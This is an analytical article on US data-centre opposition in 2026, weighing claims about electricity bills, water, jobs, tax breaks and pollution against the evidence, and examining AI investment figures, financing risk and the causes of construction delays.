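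The complaint about bills is correct for 2025 and 2026 in PJM's area. It applies well beyond towns with data centres, because customers in rural Ohio share the capacity cost of data centres in Virginia.

### One household's bill

Ryan Crow, who lives in southeastern Pennsylvania, published his October 2026 bill in *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute. Roof repairs had disconnected his solar panels for most of September, so his utility billed him for 983 kilowatt-hours, about what a household without panels might use.

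| Part of the bill | Cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity supply, at 10.79 cents per kilowatt-hour | $106.07 |
| Delivery, at 10.24 cents per kilowatt-hour | $100.66 |
| Fixed customer charge | $11.29 |
| Transmission, surcharges and taxes | $24.30 |
| Total | $242.32 |

Data centres' effect on capacity prices, which the market monitor puts at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, adds about $10.30 to the supply line. If the Dallas model's national effect on energy prices also applied, it would add another 50 cents to $2, for a total of $11 to $12, or about 5% of the bill. The true figure may be higher, because households use a lot of power at peak times, when capacity is most valuable, or lower, if the data centres help to pay for the local grid.

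An extra $130 or so a year is enough to annoy people, but it is much less than many of them probably imagine when they see a $242 bill. Crow pays almost ten times as much for delivery, and the spending behind that charge began to rise long before the AI boom. Distribution spending in America grew by 160% between 2003 and 2023.

### Bills in 2030

Forecasts are less favourable to data centres than the record up to 2024. The most quoted forecast is an increase of 6% to 29% by 2030. It comes from NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026), a press release about a study by Jeremiah Johnson and colleagues. The study used a model that finds the cheapest way to build and run power stations in 26 regions, with and without growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining. *Data Center Growth Could Increase Electricity Bills 8% Nationally*, by an overlapping team that included Blackhurst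 and Wade, gave an earlier estimate near the bottom of that range.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas in more detail. It assumes that developers will complete all 371 announced projects, which would need 38.9 gigawatts, and traces how the costs would reach households.

| Study | Area and date | Price | Increase |
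|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhurst and colleagues | US, 2030 | Generation cost | 8%, up to 25% in some regions |
| NC State | US, 2030 | Wholesale | 6% to 29%, up to 57% in some regions |
| Kay and colleagues | US, 2028 | Wholesale | About 20%, or 50% if developers build everything and run it at full power |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 | Household, May to October | 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour |

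The first two titles mention bills, but the percentages are for the cost of producing or buying power in bulk. Supply made up 44% of Crow's bill. If his supply price rose by the full 6% to 29%, his whole bill would rise by about 3% to 13%. A Texas household that used as much power as Crow would pay about $16 more in a summer month.

The Texas result depends on where companies build power stations and whether data centres share transmission costs. If companies can put new gas plants next to the data centres, the increase falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. If data centres pay no share of transmission costs, it rises to 1.87 cents. About two-thirds of the main estimate comes from wholesale prices, so a developer who paid for every new power line would remove only the third that comes from transmission charges.

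Stopping some of the projects would help Texan households less than they might expect. Building half of the announced capacity would lower the wholesale part of the increase from 1.12 to 0.71 cents, but building only a quarter would lower it just slightly further, to 0.67. Johnson's team found that spreading data centres more evenly across the country lowers the regional peaks but barely changes the national average. Virginians who push a project out of their state may therefore save money, but customers elsewhere will pay more.

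All these models assume a large construction programme, but many announced projects will never open. The national complaint about bills is therefore a reasonable prediction for 2030, but opponents sometimes present it as already true.

### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. Others use air or a closed loop of liquid, which takes much less water but usually more electricity. Most gas, coal and nuclear power stations also evaporate water, but it often comes from a different river basin, so residents who add it to the water used at the data centre can overestimate how much is taken from their own basin.

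The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. The Golf Course Superintendents Association of America estimated that American golf courses used 1.68 million acre-feet, or about 2,070 billion litres, in 2020. That is about 30 times what data centres consumed on site, and more than twice their total when electricity generation is included.

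Data centres have grown since 2023, and EPRI expects them to use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030. Even if their on-site water use quadrupled, it would be about an eighth of what golf courses use. The complaint about water does not hold nationally, and Platformer was right that critics have often overstated it.

A single project can still matter a great deal locally. The Stratos project in Utah asked for 2.3 billion litres of water a year, about 3.5% of what all American data centres consumed on site in 2023. Utah is dry, and evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when other users do too. But the developer wanted to take over a ranch's existing water rights, so the project might not have increased total water use. That depends on how much water the ranch was actually using and how much of it returned to the ground.

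The complaint about water is correct for some projects in dry places or on small water systems. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more. Residents can't tell from the size of a building whether the complaint applies to it. They need to know how it is cooled, how much water it uses on the hottest days and where the water comes from.

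### Jobs lost to AI

Total employment does not show a loss from AI. US unemployment was 4.3% in the spring of 2026. Most evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers, and three studies from the second half of the year reach different conclusions about how strong that evidence is.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), economists at Stanford, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, which accurately describes the rest of the labour market. Payroll data covering 4.6 million workers, released by Brynjolfsson's team in June, showed employment in highly exposed jobs shrinking by 3.8% a year for this age group. For workers of all ages, exposed jobs shrank by only 0.2%, according to Platformer.

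*Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

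The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The American figure is a gap between groups, which can widen because one group loses jobs or because the other gains them. The French study measured hiring and headcount separately, and one can change without the other. If ten people a year used to leave a firm and now seven do, and the firm replaces everyone who leaves, young applicants have fewer openings but the firm stays the same size. French employers may also prefer to reduce hiring because dismissing permanent staff is difficult.

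If young people are also losing out in jobs that AI can hardly affect, as the Canadian result suggests, a weak economy may explain much of the fall. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York blames remote work for much of the increase in joblessness among young American graduates, according to Platformer. Employers' explanations are not very reliable, because a chief executive may blame AI for layoffs to make the company look modern to investors.

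Given the size of the American gap and the similar pattern in France, AI is probably reducing opportunities for some young workers. The claim that it is already destroying jobs across the economy is wrong on present evidence. Refusing planning permission also does less to address the complaint about jobs than those about bills and water. A bank in Ohio can replace its junior analysts with software running in Texas, so residents who block a local data centre don't protect their own jobs.

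### Permanent jobs and tax breaks

A data centre employs many people during construction and few afterwards. According to JLARC, a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre in Virginia has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. Once it is running, it has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. At that rate, the 37 buildings of the Digital Gateway near Manassas would have had about 1,850 permanent workers, fewer than one for each of the site's 2,100 acres.

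Construction work can last for many years where companies keep building data centres. JLARC estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, including jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. Most of the 74,000 were in construction. A rural county that gets one data centre is unlikely to see the same lasting work, since the builders often come from elsewhere and leave when they finish.

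States compete for these projects with tax breaks. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on computers and other equipment, which companies replace every few years, so the exemption keeps costing the state money after a data centre opens. It was worth $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to JLARC. That is about $12,500 a year for each of the 74,000 jobs, and far more if only permanent workers are counted. Gargano and Giacoletti (2025), cited by Kay and colleagues, found that state incentives change where companies invest but don't bring a matching increase in local technology jobs.

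The opponents' point about permanent jobs is therefore correct nationally as well as locally. The evidence for their complaint about taxes is more mixed, because often one government loses revenue while another gains it. Virginia's state budget loses sales tax, while counties collect property tax on the buildings and equipment. In the counties that JLARC examined, data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. For a county near the top of that range, refusing new data centres could mean higher taxes on homes or less money for schools. A county that has granted a generous local tax break may gain very little.

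### Noise and air pollution

Noise affects only people who live close to a data centre. Cooling equipment hums day and night, and JLARC found that the hum was generally too quiet to damage hearing but could disturb neighbours because it doesn't stop at night. Platformer listed insomnia, headaches and anxiety from vibrations too low to hear among the harms of data centres. It gave no measurements, and these symptoms have many other causes. Complaints about audible noise are correct near some sites, but the claim that inaudible vibrations cause these symptoms is unproven.

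Gas turbines at data centres can add nitrogen oxides and fine particles to the air. The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI installed turbines to avoid waiting for a full grid connection. Time reported in August 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site. Tests the city commissioned in June 2025 found no pollutant at a dangerous level, but they covered only two days and did not include ozone. Both results can be right, since a large rise in the peaks may still leave the air within safe limits on most days, but neither establishes an effect on residents' health.

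Most of the pollution from data centres comes from the ordinary power stations that supply them, which are often far away. Kay and colleagues estimated that by 2025 data centres were responsible for an extra 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month. Johnson's team projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise emissions from American power generation by up to 28% by 2030. Rogelberg cited a projection that the environmental and health costs of building AI infrastructure could reach $25 billion a year. The complaint about pollution is therefore correct nationally, but moving a data centre to another county does little to reduce the pollution unless the new site has cleaner power.

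Cleaner power can raise bills. *Data Center Power Play* (2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for renewable energy, estimated that decarbonising the power sector would add $412 billion, or 7%, to wholesale electricity costs. It valued the health benefits of less local air pollution at $120 billion to $220 billion by 2050, so the case for the extra spending depends mainly on the much larger climate benefits it projected. Residents who object to both higher bills and dirtier air may find that fixing one makes the other worse, unless the data centre's owner or the taxpayer pays the extra cost.

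## Has investment in AI fallen?

Investment in AI has not fallen. The largest technology companies spent more in the three months after The Economist published its leader than in any earlier quarter, and construction spending on American data centres reached a record in October 2026. Realtid opened with the claim that investment could fail to appear. That had not happened by early December, but it still could, because developers abandon projects long before they would have spent most of the money.

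### What the largest companies spend

The five largest American technology companies had capital expenditure of $380 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter's National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Forecasters expected them to spend roughly double that in 2026.

The four main hyperscalers tell investors several times a year how much they expect to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their guidance for 2026 at three dates.

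| Company | January, $ billion | July, $ billion | October, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| All four | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The leader appeared between the first two dates, but companies also report results in April, so some of the increase may have come before the leader was published. After June the total hardly moved. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition may have caused some of the delay, but so may shortages of power or equipment, and Fitzgerald gives no reason for it.

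Actual spending kept rising. The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier, bringing the nine-month total to over $515 billion. The October guidance implies another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, which would keep spending near its record level. Spending will probably rise further, because Fitzgerald includes equipment that Amazon acquires through finance leases, while Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending.

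For 2027, Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", but neither company gives a figure. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely.

### The $710 billion and the $49.3 billion

Many reports in the summer put the hyperscalers' 2026 spending at about $710 billion. Egan (2026) wrote in *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* that the four companies would invest this sum in building data centres in the United States. That can't be right, because the sum is close to the total of their July guidance, which covers everything they buy worldwide.

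Egan's article contains a second reason for doubt. His employer, Industrial Info Resources, tracks 548 American data centres that the same four companies plan to start between 2026 and 2028. It values them at $513 billion in total, so the companies could hardly spend $710 billion on them in one year.

Egan also reported that investment in American data centres was $49.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $40.4 billion a year before. The $49.3 billion is almost certainly an annual rate, meaning what companies would spend in a year if they continued at the quarter's pace. Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* gave the Census Bureau's estimate for April as $50.7 billion, and The Real Deal's *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (2026) noted that the bureau reports annualised rates. At that rate, companies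 spent about $12 billion on construction during the quarter itself.

Read correctly, the $710 billion is more than 14 times the $49.3 billion. Most of the gap disappears in three steps:

1. Some of the money goes abroad. The research group Epoch AI uses 70% as the approximate American share of hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which leaves about $500 billion.
2. Some of it has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, $27.6 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion was outside its cloud business.
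3. Most of the rest buys computers and chips, which government statisticians count apart from buildings. The Census Bureau's figure covers only what Axios (2026) called "shells", the structures that hold the equipment. According to Axios, construction is roughly 20% of the full cost of a data centre. A fifth of $500 billion is $100 billion.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026) put American investment in computers and related equipment at an annual rate of $325.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The bureau reported that investment in the first quarter of 2026 was 73.3% higher than a year before, which works out at about $386 billion. Adding some $50 billion for buildings gives around $436 billion, not far from the hyperscalers' estimated American spending.

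The match is rough because the equipment series includes ordinary office computers and both series include purchases by other companies. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) also warned that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres. Hyperscalers' own capital expenditure may therefore understate what the industry is building for them.

### Construction since June

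The Census Bureau's series is the best place to look for an effect of local opposition, because protesters stop construction rather than chip purchases. The series covers only the United States, so it would also fall if projects moved abroad.

Investment has grown rapidly. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, reported that spending on data center construction rose in October for the eleventh month in a row, to an annual rate of $105.2 billion, 93.9% more than a year earlier. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, said spending had risen by at least 8% in each of the past five months. Together those increases come to at least 47% since May, the last full month before The Economist's leader.

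The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) shows that American spending on private office construction, the category that includes data centres, rose 39.5% from a year earlier. Total construction spending fell 2.7%, and private factory construction fell 17.9%. Without the office category, private non-residential construction would have fallen too.

The U.S. Census Bureau revises its first estimates of these figures, and warns that the underlying trend in a single category can take up to eight months to establish. It also doesn't adjust the figures for price changes, and Epoch AI notes that rising building costs make real growth in data-centre construction slower than growth in dollars. But costs would have had to almost double in a year to explain the whole increase, and nothing suggests that they did.

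Opposition may even have brought some spending forward, because a developer with a permit has a good reason to start work before the next election or moratorium. Axios wrote in September that the building frenzy had gathered strength "even as — or perhaps because — a bipartisan backlash grows", but offered no evidence that the backlash was a cause. Strong demand for computing is a simpler explanation.

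### How opposition reaches a lender

A town can make a data centre harder to finance without banning it. A developer that borrows against a tenant's promised rent draws the loan in stages during construction. Interest starts with the first instalment, but rent starts only when the building is ready. If a lawsuit or a new council delays the opening, somebody has to pay the interest in the meantime.

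A lender who worries that a dispute could end a project can charge more interest. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 4% chance of this each year, and expects to lose a quarter of its loan if it happens. The bank needs about one percentage point of extra interest to break even. On a loan of $2.5 billion that is $25 million a year, which the developer pays even if nobody protests.

The bank can instead refuse to complete the loan until the developer has every permit and the appeal period has ended. Until then, the developer must pay for land options, engineers and lawyers with its own money, which is easier for a large company than a small one. Or the bank can lend to a different project. The developer may then drop the site without a public vote, and a tracker might not list opposition as the cause.

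Some American lenders have become more careful. Reuters reported in August 2026 that banks and asset managers were looking more closely at local support and official permits before lending for new data centres, according to Ploog (2026) in *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* ("Opposition to data centres is growing"), an article for the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The banks were worried about putting a lot of work into projects that opponents might later stop or delay. Karen Fang, head of infrastructure finance at Bank of America, told Reuters that she looks mainly at whether a project is ready to go ahead and creditworthy.

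This is good evidence that lenders now ask about opposition, but weaker evidence that less money is available, since Ploog mentions no rejected loans or changes in interest rates. He also says in his headline that the AI boom is slowing, but the construction figures published four days later contradict this.

Some data-centre builders depend on lenders more than others do. Big technology companies used to pay for data centres largely with their own cash, but Fortune (2025) reported at least $175 billion of American credit deals related to data centres in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need for extra computing between 2025 and 2028.

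Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, also says that hyperscalers mostly buy a data centre's computers with their own money, while outside lenders mostly finance the buildings and power supply, often covering 70% to 80% of the cost. Local opponents can block the buildings and power supply, so they threaten the part of the investment that depends most on borrowing.

A strong tenant can protect the lender from some of this risk. A separate company, which Meta doesn't have to show on its balance sheet, borrowed $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion data centre, a project of about $30 billion. Meta can leave after four years, but it must then make up the difference if the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. Even so, the debt pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. A bank's questions about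 local support are a bigger threat to a small developer whose tenant offers no such guarantee.

### What a one-year delay costs

The damage from a delay depends mainly on how much the investor has already spent. Take a data centre that costs $10 billion, divided as in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, with a third for buildings and power ($3.3 billion) and two-thirds for computers ($6.7 billion). The other assumptions are simplifications:

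- Without a delay, the investor spends the $10 billion at once and receives $2 billion a year after running costs, starting a year later.
- The income lasts six years, the useful life that Alphabet gives for its servers. The investor then sells the buildings for what they cost.
- A delay postpones the income by a year, but doesn't change prices or rents or drive away the tenant.
- Before construction, the investor has spent only $100 million on land options, studies and lawyers.

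The return in the table is the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the money coming in is worth as much as the money going out.

| When the one-year delay happens | Already spent | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | 11.7% |
| Before construction | $0.1 billion | 11.6% |
| Buildings finished, computers not yet bought | $3.3 billion | 10.6% |
| Computers installed | $10 billion | 9.1% |
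| Computers installed, and they still go out of date on schedule | $10 billion | 6.7% |

In the last case the investor earns barely more than the 6.58% that Hyperion's lenders receive, so a project financed at that rate would make almost no profit. Borrowing also makes any loss larger relative to the investor's own money. If a property developer owns only the buildings and has borrowed 75% of their cost at 6.58%, a year without rent costs it $163 million in interest, about a fifth of the $825 million it invested.

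However, opponents usually act before construction, when a delay lowers the return by only about 0.1 percentage points. The risk of outright refusal has a larger but still small effect. If half of all such projects fail at this stage, an investor spends $100 million on a failed project for every data centre it completes, which lowers the return by about 0.3 points. This partly explains why companies have kept investing despite losing so many local disputes.

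A delay that hardly hurts the investor can still have a large effect on the spending figures. In the second row, $9.9 billion of investment moves into the following year. If many projects were delayed at once, spending could drop sharply even if they all remained profitable.

### Krugman's two walls

On 29 October, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that finance and public hostility would force companies to postpone or cancel many of their announced projects. He thought that neither would stop AI investment on its own, but that together they would "greatly slow it down".

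He was disputing a projection by Van Nieuwerburgh that this will be the biggest investment boom in American history relative to the economy. In a draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh calculated it like this:

1. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, including its computers.
2. Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts of American capacity between 2026 and 2032, which is a thousand such campuses, or $8.2 trillion.
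3. Spread over eight years, with the economy growing by 5% a year before inflation, that is about 2.8% of GDP.

By the same measure, railways averaged about 2.4% of GDP between 1865 and 1890, and the interstate highways 1.6% between 1956 and 1973. Columbia Business School, in a summary of his work, compared the 2.8% with the railway boom "at its peak". But the 2.4% is an average over 25 years, so railways may have exceeded 2.8% in their best years.

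Krugman treats the projection as more of a forecast than it is. It adds up the plans companies have announced, and Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the expansion might not fully materialise. He listed local opposition among the risks, along with shortages of power and chips. He also counted 2026 to 2032 as eight years, when it is seven. Over seven years the share would be a little above 3%, which makes the plans look even harder to carry out.

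Krugman argued that AI companies can no longer fund the buildout from their own profits and now need huge loans, while lenders have started to doubt that AI will earn enough to repay them. He pointed to cheaper Chinese models that are good enough for many customers, and to the late 1990s, when the internet changed the world but many of the companies that built it went bankrupt. Since the summer, the price of insurance against default had risen sharply for several AI companies. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, was the riskiest, and Oracle was also under strain.

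On public hostility, Krugman argued that local governments were increasingly refusing the permits that large data centres need. His best example was Project Jupiter, Oracle's large data centre in New Mexico. Officials had repeatedly rejected permits for a gas pipeline to supply it, and he considered this an important cause of Oracle's financial problems. He overstated the restrictions in New York, though. He described a halt to all construction of large new data centres, but the governor's order stops only certain state permit applications.

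Companies that expect to keep spending say customers are waiting for the capacity. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and said of the cost, "We can fund this plan". *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also treats the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as a sign of strong demand. Microsoft's lower forecast fits this view, since the company cut it because suppliers delivered late, not because it wanted less. Alphabet has already signed contracts for $924 billion of future purchases, so it can't easily stop spending.

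The reply is convincing about demand, but less convincing about the companies' finances. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is what they have left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62.4 billion over the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The four companies can keep spending for some time by borrowing, as Krugman says they must, and lenders still regard them as safe. Strong demand also doesn't guarantee a profit, and Alphabet's contracts would make its losses larger if Krugman is right about prices.

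Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies spending the most on AI risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. In their model, the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Investors need to believe a gain of that size is possible, and they may be wrong.

The evidence so far seems to support Krugman's prediction of a financial wall more strongly than his prediction of a political one. Cash flow has fallen sharply at the companies with the most money, whereas the clearest political damage is to individual projects. The strong construction figures for October don't refute him, because he didn't say when the slowdown would happen or how large it would be.

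### What worries investors

Investors have complained mostly about cash and less about opposition to AI. Egan reported in August that Alphabet and Meta had alarmed shareholders when their free cash flow turned negative. Foluso Nwanguma, who leads research on North American data centres at Industrial Info Resources, said that investors' patience with some companies was "wearing thin". She also saw more postponements and cancellations because of popular resistance, but described these as a separate problem. She still counted Amazon among the companies with plenty of cash, but by the next quarter its free cash flow was negative too.

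AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported on 14 September that investors were weighing a broader political risk, the cost of a slowdown in AI. Optimism about AI was the main reason share prices had risen over the previous year, and it had kept them high despite the American war against Iran and a surge in energy prices.

Calls to slow the AI race could hurt investment more than local protests do. A company that is refused a permit can look for another site, but a national limit on AI development would reduce the profits investors expect from every site. Share prices and lending could therefore fall before any limit took effect. But investors may weigh this risk without acting on it, and the hyperscalers' October guidance contains no sign that they have acted.

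Forecasts of AI spending were still rising in September. *Is AI crowding out other investment?*, a Project Syndicate commentary published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, reported that some analysts expected major technology companies to spend as much as $1.4 trillion by 2027. It raised almost the opposite concern to Realtid's warning, that AI companies would take so much of the available finance that other businesses would have to pay more to borrow.

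### Why an effect could still come

The Census Bureau measures construction work already done, mostly on projects that councils approved some time ago. Basu expects approved projects to keep spending high for "the next few quarters". A data centre that a county refused in September 2026 might not have started construction until well into 2027, so the October figures wouldn't reflect the refusal.

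Spending on equipment comes later still, because companies put up a building before they fill it with computers. Soto and colleagues therefore describe construction as a leading indicator of demand for computers. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which goes mostly on computers, could keep growing for a while after construction starts to fall. Long contracts also delay any drop in spending. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, and will pay for them regardless of what voters decide before then.

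Opposition can also raise recorded spending. If a developer has to buy its own generators or pay more for land in a county with less opposition, each unit of computing capacity costs more, and the extra spending counts as investment in the statistics.

Even when the effect arrives, it may be hard to see. Heatmap counted $260 billion of projects as cancelled by September. If developers would have spent that money evenly over five years, with a fifth going on buildings, construction would lose about $10 billion a year, or a tenth of October's annual rate. At the recent pace, data-centre construction grows by almost that much in a month. The loss would be smaller if many of the cancelled projects were never going to be built.

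The number of data centres starting construction would be a better early sign. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a period when capital expenditure keeps rising but construction starts level off, which they would read as a possible supply constraint or a shift in spending towards software and running costs. A shortage of places that would accept data centres would produce the same pattern, so we couldn't tell from the figures alone whether opposition was the cause.

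## Is it opposition, or a shortage of power and equipment, that delays data centres?

Shortages of power, equipment and skilled workers probably delay far more of the data centres due in 2026 than opposition does. Opponents mostly stop projects that would have opened in 2027 or later. The causes are hard to separate, because power lines and gas pipelines need permission just as data centres do.

Companies can spend record sums and still get their computing capacity late, so the growth in capital expenditure doesn't settle the matter.

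### How many data centres open on time

American data centres will need 66 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 31 in 2025 and 41 in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank's analysts expect about 60% of the capacity that developers have scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% when looking two years ahead.

The forecast of 66 gigawatts already seems to allow for these delays. It assumes that data centres use 70% of the 95 gigawatts of capacity available by the end of 2027. That capacity includes 13.6 gigawatts added in 2026, which is almost the sum of the 2.2 that opened in the first quarter and the 11.5 that the bank expected in the rest of the year after adjusting for delays. Cutting the 66 gigawatts by another 40% or 50% would therefore count the delays twice. The mistake is easy to make because Ploog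 gave the forecast first and then warned that many of the buildings would be late.

451 Research, part of S&P Global, expected data centres to draw 82.3 gigawatts from American utilities in 2026, twice Goldman's figure. The two firms must be measuring different things, since both expected growth of about 30% over 2025.

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, made the best-known prediction of delays. It tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open in 2026. In February, Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of that capacity would be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that only 5 gigawatts was under construction and that a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

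Sightline's figures cover the whole world and refer mostly to delays. The firm knew of only nine cancelled projects. Within weeks, though, some news outlets reported that developers had cancelled half of America's data centres. Even if half the planned capacity were late, 8 gigawatts would still open in 2026, more than the record of nearly 6 set in 2025.

### How 2026 has turned out

There is no final count for 2026 yet, but the evidence so far suggests that it will be a record year in which many projects are late.

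American data centres added 2.2 gigawatts in the first quarter, slightly more than the quarterly average for 2025, when they added 8.5 over the year. To reach Goldman's forecast, they would have to add an average of 3.8 gigawatts a quarter for the rest of the year. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that construction reached a record in the first half of the year and that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant.

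SynMax, a data analysis firm, told the Financial Times that nearly 40% of American projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay, according to Index.vn. Some large sites were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. SynMax's estimate is close to the 40% that Goldman expected to be late, and in the middle of Sightline's range.

A July report that seemed to confirm Sightline's prediction added no new evidence. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed its figures to a firm called Currence. They match Sightline's from February, including the 777 projects and the 5 gigawatts under construction, so they can't show what happened after that.

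Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, rejected the prediction altogether. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts of data-centre construction. In the six months to June, the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those that companies rent. They argued that Sightline's list includes too many speculative projects from inexperienced developers and misses much of the real construction. They said their satellite images showed that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States.

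SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in discrediting a rival, and it dismissed the other forecasts as careless work done with AI tools without showing that this was true of Sightline's. But Goldman's figures support SemiAnalysis's main criticism. Goldman counted 8.5 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States in 2025, while Sightline counted nearly 6 for the whole world. Sightline's own analyst, Olivia Wang, told Latitude Media (2026) that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. The 30% to 50% estimate is therefore probably too high for the industry as a whole, though it may be right for the projects on Sightline's list.

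Data centres were often late before 2026 too. Goldman found that in the past about 72% of those scheduled to open within a year opened on time, which means about 28% did not. Sightline found a similar share, 26%, among projects due in 2025. Delays have become more common since, but more than a quarter of projects would have been late anyway.

### Queues, parts and workers

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. The utility first has to study the effect on its other customers, and then often has to reinforce the network. Rives and Dlin (2026) quoted John Ketchum, chief executive of the electricity company NextEra Energy, as saying that the process takes five to seven years in some parts of America. Knuhtsen and colleagues gave seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas.

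Speculative projects lengthen the queues, because developers often apply at more sites than they will use. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues considered 311 gigawatts of this unlikely to be real. Texas now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative applications have slowed.

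Proposed American data centres totalling 600 gigawatts had yet to secure power, while those with signed utility agreements totalled 183 gigawatts, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*.

A shortage of electrical equipment is the next obstacle. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or run machines, and circuit breakers cut the current when something goes wrong. Together with batteries they make up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, but nobody can open one without them, as an executive at the developer Crusoe told Bloomberg (repeated in CleanTechnica's *Good News*, 2026). The transformers that connect power stations to the grid take more than three years on average to arrive. Manufacturers can't catch up quickly. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced a new American plant in September 2025 but doesn't expect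 to open it until 2028.

Companies that want to generate their own electricity must also queue for gas turbines. Several large manufacturers of power equipment have sold their main production for the next three to four years. Buyers now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to keep their place, which favours large companies over small ones.

Electricians and other skilled workers are scarce too. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 63% of respondents from the data-centre industry called the shortage of skilled workers their main challenge.

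Some delays exist only because the original date was unrealistic. In February 2025 the developer Cloudburst announced that part of a Texas campus would open by the third quarter of 2026, though it still lacked many of the necessary approvals. Another developer, Energy Abundance, promised 300 megawatts in 2026 from a campus called Data City, but satellite images show no sign of construction. A tracker that takes such dates from press releases will record these projects as delayed when the dates pass.

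DataOne's data centre in New Jersey, built for the computing company Nebius, is a more ordinary case. DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and fitting the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building, so the work probably lasted 10 or 11 months. That was still fast by industry standards. Knuhtsen and colleagues mentioned no opposition to the project.

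### How much of the delay comes from opposition

Forecasters usually list the causes of delay without saying how many gigawatts each accounts for. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline named power constraints, opposition and shortages of grid equipment together. Wang called opposition "a true material driver of attrition", meaning that projects drop out and don't just run late. Goldman's analysts considered shortages of supplies and labour the most common causes of delay, and did not include opposition in their explanations.

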